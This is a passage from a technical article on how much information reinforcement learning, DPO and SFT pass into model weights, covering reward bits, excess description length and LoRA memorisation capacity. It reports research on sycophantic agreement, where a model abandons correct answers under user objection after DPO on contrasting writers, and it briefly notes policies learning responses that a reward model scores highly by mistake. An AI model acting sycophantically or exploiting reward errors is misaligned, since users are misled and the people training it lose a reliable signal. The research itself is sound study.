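The gradient on the right is a list of as many numbers as there are trainable weights, and it gives the direction that makes the response more probable. The advantage, $\text{Adv}$, is the reward minus a baseline such as the group's average. It determines how far to move, and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. The gradient depends on the current policy and on the response it happened to produce, but not on the reward function. Everything the update can reveal about the reward function $r$ therefore comes through the advantage, and the data processing inequality gives

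$$I(G; r \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv}) \le \log_2 B,$$

where $B$ is the number of values the advantage can take. The limit is the same for a response of ten tokens or ten thousand, and for a small model or a large one. Thinking Machines writes this as O(1) bits per episode, meaning a constant number, against O(number of tokens) for supervised learning. With thousands of tokens per episode, reinforcement learning would absorb about a thousand times less information per token.

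The article then applies the argument to one of its own training runs, which used about 10,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, with 32 responses to each. At 1 bit per response, the run supplies 320,000 bits. The smallest ordinary adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, which has rank 1, has 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits. The tighter limit for problems with one correct answer would reduce the estimate to about 50,000 bits.

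The same arithmetic gives 5.3 million bits for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question. Schulman and his colleagues predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its results, but they did not test this.

In reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the runs. This held on both MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, at the best learning rate for each setting. A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base on harder problems gave almost identical learning curves for full fine-tuning and for adapters of different ranks, including on unseen problems from the AIME mathematics competition. To match full fine-tuning, adapters had to be on all layers, or at least on those that hold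 most of the parameters, and needed a learning rate about ten times higher. In SFT, however, low-rank adapters fell behind full fine-tuning after a number of steps that depended on their rank, which is consistent with their having reached the limit of their capacity.

These experiments show that whatever the models learned through reinforcement learning fits into 3 million parameters. The amount learned could be well below 320,000 bits, since a run that needed only 3,000 bits would have produced the same match. The smaller figure may be more accurate, because Morris and colleagues obtained most of the improvement on GSM8K by training just 13 parameters.

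The bound also does not apply to all reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines notes that an algorithm could extract more from each episode if it also learned to predict its observations. But a policy that never succeeds learns nothing from its rewards, however many episodes it produces. A thousandfold difference in signal per token also need not produce an equally large difference in the weights. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found that, at equal accuracy on addition problems, SFT stored only about three times as much information about its training examples as GRPO.

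### Does the shortage of bits matter?

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining. A reinforcement learning episode supplies at most 1 bit, whether it is a reasoning task of 10,000 tokens or a long software task of a million. Ord concludes that moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

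Rewards carry even less information when the pass rate is low. A policy that starts at a pass rate of 0.001% needs four tenfold improvements to reach 10%, and for most of that range each reward carries less than a tenth of a bit. If each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computation, as scaling laws for pretraining suggest, most of the computation goes into episodes that provide almost no information. This would explain why reinforcement learning works best on models that already succeed some of the time, and why it often seems to bring out abilities a model already had.

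Reinforcement learning can improve a model faster than the scarcity of its training signal would suggest. Morris and colleagues raised a model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 95% by training on 7,500 problems three times, with four responses per problem each time. That makes 90,000 rewards, or at most 90,000 bits. By Ord's estimate, pretraining would supply that many bits in about 30,000 tokens of ordinary text, too few to expect a similar improvement.

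One argument is that reinforcement learning provides few bits but they are about the task, while most of the bits in pretraining are about something else. Morris and colleagues make a similar argument comparing reinforcement learning with SFT. In reinforcement learning, features that help a response succeed are correlated with the reward, so their effects accumulate over many samples, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out. In SFT, the example responses have no reward attached, so the model has to learn their incidental wording along with whatever made them good. On this view, reinforcement learning can make large gains on a task when the policy needs only a small correction, but it could not teach a model English from scratch.

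This explains the speed of learning better than a count of bits does, but it doesn't fully explain why reinforcement learning outperforms imitation. Suppose a policy samples its own responses, keeps the successes and imitates them. The average update is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, which is the policy gradient without a baseline, so at that step imitation trains on as much irrelevant wording as reinforcement learning does. Any advantage of reinforcement learning over this kind of imitation must have another source, perhaps learning from failures or drawing fresh samples after every update. Morris and colleagues compared GRPO with SFT on solutions that the policy had not written, and they acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

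Rewards also contain noise. A lucky guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning, and one bit can't show which of 10,000 tokens made the difference. Neither side has measured how many bits a given improvement requires, so it is unclear whether 90,000 bits is a lot or a little.

Ord accepts part of the reply. He writes that the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth little to users, whereas success at a task nearly always matters. He also says his figures are upper bounds that training may not reach. His best guess is that the shortage of bits limits breadth, so reinforcement learning could make a model excellent at the tasks its developers choose without producing the unplanned improvements elsewhere that came with larger pretraining runs. He offers no direct measurement of this.

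He also connects the shortage to the amount of computation needed for scaling. *How well does RL scale* estimates that reinforcement learning would need about 1,000,000 times more computation to match the improvement from one generation of GPT models to the next, where pretraining needed about 100 times more. The theory does not predict this difference. If every episode supplied a thousandth of the information, learning would take a thousand times more computation throughout, but ten times the computation would still yield ten times the bits. Each further gain would be harder than the last only if the bits per token kept falling. They do fall when episodes grow longer during training, so the theory may explain some of the extra computation, but it is not clear that it explains all of it.

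### What a reward model can pass on

In the experiments on mathematics, a program checked the answers, but in preference training the reward usually comes from a reward model, so the bits describe that model. They can far outnumber the bits in the labels it was trained on. For example, a reward model trained on the 161,000 labels of HH-RLHF could give 16-bit scores to a million responses, which would supply up to 16 million bits, about 100 times the most that the labels could contain.

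Information about people's preferences reaches the policy through the labels and then the reward model. By the data processing inequality, the policy can't learn more about those preferences from the reward model's scores than the reward model contains. More episodes don't raise this limit, though they let the policy learn more precisely which responses the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. New human labels can add information about preferences. The same limit applies when Qwen3-8B generates its own advice, which can't contain more information about what people want than the model and its scoring criteria do.

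If only the information in the data mattered, leaving out the reward model, as DPO does, should do no harm. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and reinforcement learning from a reward model have the same optimal policy under idealised conditions, mainly perfect optimisation and a set of possible reward models that matches the set of possible policies.

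In practice the results differed. Swamy and colleagues trained models to write summaries, first with ordinary DPO on human comparisons. They then trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint. For each prompt, they sampled 25 summaries from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO with the top summary as preferred and the bottom one as rejected. GPT-4o, as judge, rated the policies trained this second way higher. A round of this training, which used no new human labels, improved even a policy that had already undergone ordinary DPO.

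Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Giving the policy almost three times as many prompts, with new samples and scores, barely helped, so the benefit did not come simply from having more data. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. Training can then find a fairly simple reward model that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning has to consider only the policies that are best according to some simple reward model, whereas DPO searches through all policies. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best summary from a set of samples as one the same size as the policy.

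A training method may extract only part of the information in the labels. A separate reward model predicted unseen labels better than the reward implied by the DPO policy did, even though both had learned from the same comparisons. The reward model had therefore learned more from the labels, and its scores on new samples could pass some of that extra information to the policy.

### What the texts in a comparison reveal

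DPO's update raises the probability of one response and lowers that of another, and the label determines which one is raised. If the two responses were produced without regard to people's preferences, only the label carries information about those preferences, and it carries at most 1 bit. But the responses also carry information about whoever wrote them. When the preferred and rejected responses come from different writers, DPO can learn how the writers differ.

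In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built a dataset in which the only signal is the difference between the preferred and rejected responses. A model with 3 billion parameters wrote every preferred response, a model with 1.5 billion wrote every rejected one, and no judge compared them. DPO on these pairs brought an 8-billion-parameter model to the same average performance on 11 benchmarks as Tülu 3, which started from the same checkpoint but trained on responses from much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge.

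A short calculation shows what DPO can learn from such pairs. Let $p_S(y)$ and $p_W(y)$ be the probabilities that the strong and the weak model give to a response. Someone who sees responses $a$ and $b$ in random order, and knows that each model wrote one of them, should believe that the strong model wrote $a$ with probability

$$\frac{p_S(a)\,p_W(b)}{p_S(a)\,p_W(b)+p_S(b)\,p_W(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_S(a)}{p_W(a)} - \log\frac{p_S(b)}{p_W(b)}\right).$$

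This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward $\log\,(p_S/p_W)$. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) identifies this log-ratio as the reward that best explains the labels. If DPO fitted it perfectly, the new policy would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(p_S/p_W)^{1/\beta}$. Any habit more common in the strong model than in the weak one would become more common in the policy, whether or not anyone intended it, and a small $\beta$ would exaggerate the difference between the two models.

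Geng and colleagues demonstrated the exaggeration with bold section headings. Their model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response before training. SFT on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but DPO raised it to 81.1 when the preferred response in each pair had three headings and the other had two. DPO lowered it to 1.1 when the labels were reversed, and left it almost unchanged at 6.1 when both responses had three headings. The labels all give the same answer to one yes-or-no question, whether more headings are better, so together they contain about 1 bit. The change was large because DPO pushed the policy far in the direction set by that bit.

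Differences between the models that wrote the responses can also transfer to the trained model when no one can see them in the texts. Blank and colleagues measured sycophantic agreement by asking a model factual questions that it answered correctly, objecting to the answers, and counting how often it switched to a wrong one. Olmo 3 switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. In half of the DPO comparisons, the preferred response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B switched to a wrong answer 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on only these comparisons gave a rate of 35%, and training on them with the labels reversed gave 0.6%.

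The training data contained no clear example of the behaviour. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn, and the model did not give up a correct answer in any of the 11 where a user corrected a fact. Across 15 pairs of writers, the log ratio of the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. SFT on the preferred responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did, which suggests that much of the signal came from the contrast between the two writers.

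The writers' habits can also crowd out the intended lesson. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how well a single surface feature, such as the use of bullet points, predicts the label. If the strong model shows the feature in a fraction $p_c$ of its responses and the weak model in a fraction $p_r$, a guess based on that feature alone is right with probability

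$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert.$$

For example, if the strong model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the weak model in 30%, the guess is right 75% of the time, and this habit supplies about 0.34 bits of the label's 1 bit. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't weaken the shortcut.

Curci and colleagues got much worse results than Geng and colleagues had reported from pairs in which the larger model's response is always preferred. On a small model from the Olmo 2 family, DPO with responses from many models and a language model as the judge raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while pairs from two fixed models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Drawing responses from more models, while still preferring the larger one's response, recovered part of the lost performance for most of the models they trained. The two groups used different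 starting models and prompts, which may partly explain the conflict.

*Olmo 3* (2025) combined judged pairs of responses from many models with pairs from two fixed models, and found that each kind improved different tasks. A policy could learn the shortcut of writing longer answers from either kind. Before filtering, the preferred response was longer than the rejected one by at least 538 tokens in a fifth of the judged pairs, and by at least 564 tokens in a fifth of the pairs from two fixed models.

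## How can absorbed information be measured during training?

Absorbed information is the part of the training signal that helps the final model predict new data. Developers can calculate it from losses they already record during SFT, and a similar calculation works for preference labels.

### Sending the labels one at a time

The method is *prequential coding*, short for "predictive sequential". Donoway and colleagues explain it with a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, who have identical copies of the model before training. They have agreed on every detail of the training procedure, including the learning rate and the random seed. Both have the inputs, such as a list of questions, but only Alice has the labels, which in SFT are the responses to imitate. Alice wants Bob to end up with the same trained model as hers. She could send him billions of weights, but she can also send the labels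 and let him do the training:

1. Alice encodes the first label using the current model, so a label with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits.
2. Bob decodes it with his identical copy.
3. Both train on that example in the same way, which keeps their models identical.
4. They repeat this with the next label.

If $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights after $i-1$ examples, the total cost is

$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i).$$

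The total length of Alice's message is the area under the training-loss curve during the first pass through the data. Further passes add nothing to it, because Bob already has the labels and can continue training on his own. When training uses batches, Alice encodes a whole batch before either of them updates the model.

Some of these bits describe patterns that the model learns, and others describe details that it still can't predict after training. *Excess description length* (EDL) separates the two by subtracting what the final model, with weights $\theta^*$, would need for $n$ new labels:

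$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*),$$

where $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average loss on held-out data. Suppose that four labels cost 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits, and that the final model needs 1 bit for a new label. Alice sends 7 bits, the final model would need 4 for four new labels, and the EDL is 3 bits.

The calculation works because the model has not yet trained on a label when Alice encodes it, so on average the label takes as many bits to encode as a held-out label would at that stage of training. In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) checked a version of this for examples that a model reads in its prompt, without changing its weights. GPT-2's code lengths for successive parts of the prompt stayed within two standard errors of the learning curves they measured on held-out data.

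### Choosing what to subtract

Other researchers subtract the final model's loss on the training data instead, as Blier and Ollivier did. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls the result *regret* and treats it as a penalty for the model's complexity. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) subtracts the same loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) interprets the area between the loss curve and its final level as the description length of the trained model.

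Regret exceeds EDL by $n$ times the gap between held-out loss and training loss, so it includes memorised bits, even those of random data. Tan and colleagues and *How much can language models memorize?* measure these memorised bits on purpose.

*Surplus description length* (SDL), which Whitney and colleagues introduced in 2021, subtracts $n$ times the lowest expected loss that any setting of the weights could reach. That loss is usually unknown for a language model. On average, SDL is never smaller than EDL, since the final model can't do better than the best possible one. If training on 10,000 examples ends at a loss of 0.85 bits per example when 0.80 was possible, SDL is 500 bits higher than EDL.

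Donoway and colleagues prove that the difference per example disappears as the dataset grows if training approaches the best possible loss, but the total difference can remain. For an ideal learner estimating $d$ weights, the excess loss after $n$ examples is about $d/2n$ nats, so the total difference settles at about $d/2$ nats. For 32 weights, the number of features that Movva and colleagues extracted from preference data, that is about 23 bits.

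$\text{EDL}/n$ is a lower bound on how much training improves the expected loss, although Donoway and colleagues describe EDL as an upper bound. In their equation, the improvement equals $\text{EDL}/n$ plus the drop from the initial loss to the average loss during the first pass, and that drop isn't negative under their assumptions. For example, suppose a model learns everything from the first of 1,000 examples, and its loss falls from 1 bit to 0. The EDL per example is 0.001 bits, but every later prediction improves by 1 bit.

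### When the result can be negative

EDL is non-negative on average under two conditions. The training examples and the held-out data must be independent samples from the same distribution, and no update may raise the expected loss on that distribution, averaged over the randomness in the update. Even then, a single measurement can fall slightly below zero by chance. The second condition can fail if the learning rate is high enough to make the loss oscillate, or if training continues long after the held-out loss stops improving.

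Random labels have an expected EDL of zero only if the model doesn't become overconfident. If a model memorises 10,000 coin tosses over many passes and then predicts every new toss with 99% confidence, it will be wrong half the time, and encoding each new toss will take 3.3 bits on average. Alice sent about 10,000 bits, but encoding 10,000 new tosses with the final model would take about 33,000, so the EDL is about −23,000 bits. Stopping training before the held-out loss rises avoids this.

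Random labels can also give a positive EDL if the model initially gives probability to labels that never occur. Suppose the correct answers are "Yes" and "No" in random order, but the model starts with a probability of one quarter each for "Yes", "No", "yes" and "no". Learning to use capitals saves 1 bit per answer, although the model still can't predict which answer is right. Chlon and Huang call such a saving *prior repair*. They prove that the average number of bits saved on a new query equals the information the model has stored about the query, plus prior repair, minus a loss for stored information that the model doesn't use well. Examples with random labels in a prompt can improve a model's answers for the same reason, because they show the format, the possible labels and the subject.

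### One example, and many rare ones

A few absorbed bits can also improve many predictions. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct answers. If a model considers the three styles equally likely, one example that shows which style the task requires takes 1.6 bits to encode, and the EDL is also 1.6 bits. Every later answer then takes 1.6 fewer bits to encode, which saves about 1,600 bits over 1,000 questions.

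Their formal version of this case assumes that only one of $m$ rules fits the observed label and that equally many rules predict each of the $k$ possible labels. Together, these assumptions imply $k = m$, so the $\log k$ bits the example adds to EDL equal the $\log m$ bits of uncertainty it removes.

Rules that apply only to rare inputs have little effect on averages. A rule that lowers the loss by 1 bit on 1% of inputs lowers the expected loss by only 0.01 bits, but the total EDL needn't be small. Suppose the model needs 100 relevant examples to learn the rule, and its loss on them falls steadily from 1 bit to 0. The total EDL is about 50 bits whether those examples make up the whole dataset or are scattered among 10,000 others, but the EDL per example is 0.5 bits in the first case and about 0.005 in the second. So a model that learns to refuse one rare kind of dangerous request could have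 a very low EDL per example.

### Eliciting and teaching

Donoway and colleagues developed EDL to distinguish whether training elicits an ability that a model already has but doesn't show, or teaches it a new one. Test scores alone can't distinguish the two, because in either case the model may fail a test before training and pass it afterwards. The difference matters for safety because someone with little data or computing power could elicit a dangerous ability that a model already has.

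Their simplest model of teaching is a task made up of $K$ separate concepts. Each example shows one concept at random, and once the model has seen a concept it saves $\Delta$ bits on every later example of it. The expected EDL after $n$ examples is approximately

$$K\Delta\left[1-\left(1+\frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right].$$

The first few examples add little to EDL because the model still does badly on most new inputs, which involve concepts it hasn't seen. EDL per example then rises until $n$ is about $1.8K$ and falls afterwards, as new examples repeat familiar concepts. In elicitation, by contrast, the first examples contribute most of the EDL, and EDL per example falls as the dataset grows.

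Learning the answer format can hide this difference. Suppose a task has 100 concepts of 1 bit each, and every answer begins with a fixed phrase that takes 10 bits to encode at first, a number that halves after each example.

| Examples | EDL per example, concepts only | EDL per example, concepts and format |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 bits | 1.09 bits |
| 40 | 0.15 bits | 0.65 bits |
| 100 | 0.26 bits | 0.46 bits |
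| 200 | 0.30 bits | 0.40 bits |

EDL per example shows the rise expected from teaching when only the concepts are counted. When the count also includes the format, EDL per example falls throughout, which makes the task look like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the answer tokens or teaching the format beforehand.

They also preview experiments from a companion paper, apparently *Bits That Count*. The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model trained on simple children's stories. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to reach a large share of its best performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked, to a comparable level, took orders of magnitude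 more information. Randomly shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero.

The best evidence that prior knowledge causes the difference comes from an intervention. When the researchers first taught models a skill that the task required, such as multiplication, the information needed for the task itself fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from that of teaching to that of elicitation.

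The experiments also compared LoRA adapters with full fine-tuning. Adapters began to do much worse than full fine-tuning when EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter in elicitation, but only above 1 bit in teaching. The lower threshold can't be an adapter's storage limit, because adapters absorbed far more per parameter when learning new abilities. Donoway and colleagues leave the reason for the thresholds open.

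*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured how many parameters elicitation needs. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. A hundred 16-bit parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, so the changes that closed up to half the gap were also small when measured in bits.

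A low EDL doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because a model can quickly learn a simple, entirely new rule, such as ending every answer with a particular word. A low learning rate would raise the EDL for the same final model, so a high EDL doesn't prove that training taught anything complicated. Teaching a prerequisite first and measuring again with the same training procedure is a more convincing test than a single EDL figure. These results come from supervised training, and nobody has shown that the same thresholds apply to preference data.

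### Counting the bits in preference labels

The definition of EDL also applies to DPO because DPO, like SFT, trains a model to predict labels. Alice and Bob now both have the prompts and the response pairs, with each pair in random order, and Alice sends only which response the annotator preferred. The length of her message is the DPO loss in bits, which starts at exactly 1 bit per label.

Suppose the loss then falls in a straight line from 1.00 to 0.85 bits over the first 2,000 labels and stays there, and the final held-out loss is also 0.85. Alice sends an average of 0.925 bits per label for the first 2,000 labels, which is 0.075 more than she would send using the final policy. The absorbed information is therefore 2,000 × 0.075, or 150 bits. Further labels don't change this result. With 10,000 labels, Alice sends 8,650 bits in total, which is still 150 more than the 8,500 she would send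 for 10,000 new labels using the final policy.

This sum is sensitive to small changes in the final loss. If more passes through the 10,000 labels lowered the held-out loss to 0.84 bits, the absorbed information would rise from 150 to 250 bits. A measurement error of 0.01 bits would also shift the total by 100 bits. If the policy predicts every label with 72% confidence and is right 72% of the time, the loss per label has a standard deviation of about 0.6 bits. Testing on 2,000 held-out comparisons then leaves an error of about 0.014 bits in the final loss, or 140 bits in the total, which is almost as large as the 150 bits being measured. Developers could reduce the error to roughly a tenth of that by testing the early checkpoints and the final policy on the same held-out comparisons, because they would then need to add up differences only over the first 2,000 labels.

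The result also depends on calibration, meaning how well the policy's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a policy ranks 70% of new pairs correctly. If it is always 70% confident, encoding a label takes 0.88 bits on average. At 51% confidence it takes 0.99 bits, and at 99% it takes 2.0, twice as many as random guessing. The policy would seem to have absorbed very different amounts of information in the three cases, even though it ranks the responses identically.

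In the DPO loss, $\beta$ directly affects confidence because it multiplies the log ratios. For 70% confidence, the log ratios of the two responses must differ by 8.5 nats if $\beta$ is 0.1, but by 85 nats if it is 0.01. Developers choose $\beta$ to control how far the policy moves from the reference model, so the value they choose may be poor for predicting labels. A fairer calculation would replace $\beta$ with a constant fitted on separate comparisons.

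Even a well-calibrated figure measures only how the policy ranks responses, not what it writes. If training makes both responses in a pair a thousand times less probable, the loss stays the same, but the lost probability goes to other responses, which may be better or worse. The figure also doesn't measure how much behaviour changes, as Geng and colleagues' experiment with section headings showed.

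The count also leaves out the response texts, because Bob already has them. A policy can learn the writers' habits from these texts, so the total information it learns from preference data can exceed the label information it absorbs.

The same calculation works for a reward model, which also predicts labels. GRPO uses rewards to adjust the policy but doesn't predict them, so researchers can add up a code length only if they train a second model to predict the rewards.

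### Preference information inside the model

EDL measures what a model gains over a training run. One can also test whether a model's internal state at a single moment distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning is Forgetting*, using 10,000 samples from the preference data of Tülu, a family of openly documented models.

A language model represents each token at each layer as a vector, a long list of numbers. Conklin and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1, so that only its direction mattered, and compared it with a set of randomly chosen directions. They assigned each vector partly to every direction, with more weight on the nearest ones. Averaging these weights over all tokens and samples gives a probability distribution over directions, which has an entropy. Preference information is how much this entropy falls,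 on average, when one considers preferred and rejected responses separately:

$$I(Z;\text{label}) = H(Z) - \tfrac12 H(Z \mid \text{preferred}) - \tfrac12 H(Z \mid \text{rejected}).$$

The formula assumes equal numbers of preferred and rejected responses. Conklin and colleagues divide each entropy by its maximum and average over layers, so their results are fractions rather than bits. They caution that the estimates depend on the sample and are useful mainly for comparing models on the same data.

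Across 47 models with public weights, preference information had a correlation of 0.76 with average performance on six benchmarks, compared with 0.52 for a measure of how efficiently the models compressed ordinary web text. Preference information also predicted how well models followed instructions, which the compression measure didn't. A more capable model may represent all kinds of differences between texts more clearly, including those that people care about, so these correlations don't show that adding preference information makes a model better.

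Comparing models before and after post-training is more relevant to fine-tuning. Conklin and colleagues found that post-training can increase preference information in models from two families while hardly changing how much the vectors reveal about the input text overall. They suggest that pretraining determines broadly how a model compresses text and that post-training edits what the compressed version contains. Post-training usually includes SFT as well as preference training, so the increase may not come from preference labels.

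A model can also represent a preference without acting on it. For instance, it might distinguish polite from blunt responses perfectly and still write blunt ones. DPO could then change its behaviour by connecting this existing distinction to its outputs. The preference information in the vectors would barely change, but EDL would include the bits needed to learn which kind of response people prefer. The increase that Conklin and colleagues observed suggests that post-training sometimes also makes the distinction clearer.

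Their method can also miss distinctions. Because it averages over all tokens, it would barely detect the difference between two proofs that are identical except for one wrong symbol, even if the model recognises the error. EDL would detect the difference if the policy used the error to predict the label.

Prequential coding can also measure information in a model's internal vectors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a method that trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict labels from these vectors and adds up the bits needed to encode each label before the probe trains on it. Applied to the same comparisons before and after DPO, the method would show in bits how much easier the preferences had become to read from the vectors. If the total fell from 9,000 to 8,800 bits, for example, the labels would take 200 fewer bits to encode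 using the new vectors. This reduction would differ from the EDL of the DPO run because the probe's total depends on how simply the vectors express the preference, not on whether the policy follows it.

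## How much can the weights store, and how much of that room does fine-tuning use?

Besides absorbed information, a model's weights can store memories of particular training examples, including an annotator's mistake on a single comparison. Researchers have measured how much of this memorized detail the weights can hold and, in a few experiments, how much of that capacity fine-tuning uses.

### Measuring memory with random tokens

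Ordinary text is a poor test of memory because a model that gives the correct value of 2<sup>100</sup>, for example, may have memorised the digits or calculated them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this ambiguity by training models on tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore takes $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits to encode, and a sequence of 64 tokens takes 704 bits. No token helps to predict another, so there are no general patterns to learn. If a trained model encodes one of its training sequences in 100 bits, its weights must hold the other 604 bits.

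The researchers trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, for a million steps each. The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. The researchers took the highest total as their estimate of storage capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters could hold about 5,000 of the sequences. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit parameters raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

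These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that would store the most. They also depend on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment on much smaller transformers, which stored about 0.8 bits per parameter when memorising random labels for random inputs.

### What a LoRA adapter can hold

A LoRA adapter has to store information by changing the output of a frozen network, which could make its parameters less useful as memory. Tan and colleagues tested this with the same kind of 704-bit sequences. Their main base model had 2.2 million parameters and had learned to predict Wikipedia text. Because it expected text, it needed 1,165 bits on average to encode a random sequence, so an adapter had to undo those expectations before it could store anything measurable. If $\ell(x)$ is the number of bits that the adapted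 model needs for sequence $x$, the number of memorised bits is

$$m(x) = \max\big(0,\; 704 - \ell(x)\big).$$

An adapter that shortens the encoding of a sequence from 1,165 to 720 bits is counted as memorising nothing, while one that shortens it to 600 bits is counted as memorising 104 bits. On sequences the adapters had never seen, the measure stayed below 0.25 bits, so it was not counting chance matches.

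| What training could change | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights of the model | 2,215,488 | 3.95 | 8,750,000 |
| LoRA on all projections, rank 16 | 196,608 | 3.40 | 668,000 |
| LoRA on MLP projections, rank 5 | 38,400 | 3.06 | 118,000 |
| LoRA on all projections, rank 3 | 36,864 | 2.99 | 110,000 |
| LoRA on attention projections, rank 8 | 36,864 | 2.03 | 75,000 |
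| LoRA on all projections, rank 1 | 12,288 | 2.39 | 29,000 |
| 190 trained vectors in front of the input | 36,480 | 0.19 | 7,000 |

The table gives Tan and colleagues' results after 256,000 training steps, and each total is the product of the two columns before it. Full fine-tuning came close to the figure for models trained from scratch. LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, with higher ranks storing more. A rank-16 adapter has 16 times as many parameters as a rank-1 adapter but about 23 times the capacity.

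How much an adapter can store depends on where it is placed as well as on its size. A transformer has attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. With nearly the same number of parameters, an adapter on the MLP layers stored about 50% more per parameter than one on the attention layers. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with half a billion parameters, it stored more than four times as much, though the attention adapters there were sensitive to the learning rate and better settings might narrow the gap. This may be because an MLP adapter changes the prediction at a position directly, while an attention adapter works through averages over earlier positions.

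The scale of the frozen model's outputs can also limit how much an adapter stores. When Tan and colleagues attached a rank-16 adapter to a randomly initialised model, it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter after 64,000 steps, compared with 2.80 on the model that had learned Wikipedia text. The random model's output layer produced such small numbers that no adapter could raise the probability of any token above about 2%. Encoding a token at that probability takes between 5 and 6 bits, so at least half of each token's 11 bits were out of reach. With one added trainable number that multiplied all the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one. Pretraining therefore gives an adapter no extra room for random data.

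All of these are lower bounds too. Longer training kept raising the totals, though more and more slowly. Between 128,000 and 256,000 steps, the adapters gained 2% to 7%. On pretrained models, most runs stopped at 16,000 steps, when the totals were still climbing. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B held 2.22 bits per parameter at that point and 2.53 after 64,000 steps. The measure also ignores partial learning. When the dataset was much larger than an adapter could hold, training sometimes brought every sequence closer to 704 bits without getting any below it, so the measured storage was zero.

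### What SFT and GRPO stored

Random sequences are designed to fill the weights. To see how much memory an ordinary task takes up, Tan and colleagues trained rank-4 adapters, each with 2.2 million parameters, on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using three passes through 2,000 three-digit addition problems. One set of adapters learned by SFT on the correct answers. The other learned by GRPO, with eight sampled answers per problem on each pass and a reward for each correct one. Both methods raised the model's accuracy on unseen problems from 77% to about 95%.

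The saving on a training answer is the number of bits by which fine-tuning shortens its encoding. Part of that saving comes from getting better at addition, which also shortens the encoding of unseen answers. The memory specific to the training examples is therefore the total saving on the 2,000 training answers minus the total saving on 2,000 unseen ones:

$$G = \sum_{\text{training}} \big(\ell_0(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x)\big) - \sum_{\text{unseen}} \big(\ell_0(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x)\big),$$

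where $\ell_0$ is the code length before fine-tuning and $\ell$ the code length after it. One set of problems might happen to be easier to improve on than the other, so the researchers also trained control adapters on a third set and computed $G$ for those.

For SFT, $G$ was 215 bits, compared with 22 for the controls, which leaves about 193 bits of memory. For GRPO, the figures were 113 and 55, which leaves about 57. That is roughly 0.1 bits per training example for SFT and 0.03 for GRPO. With only three runs per method, the standard errors are about 24 bits for SFT and 9 for GRPO, so the gap is real, but the ratio could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 4. Each method also ran at its own usual settings, so SFT had a learning rate ten times higher and no KL penalty. Both differences could have widened the gap.

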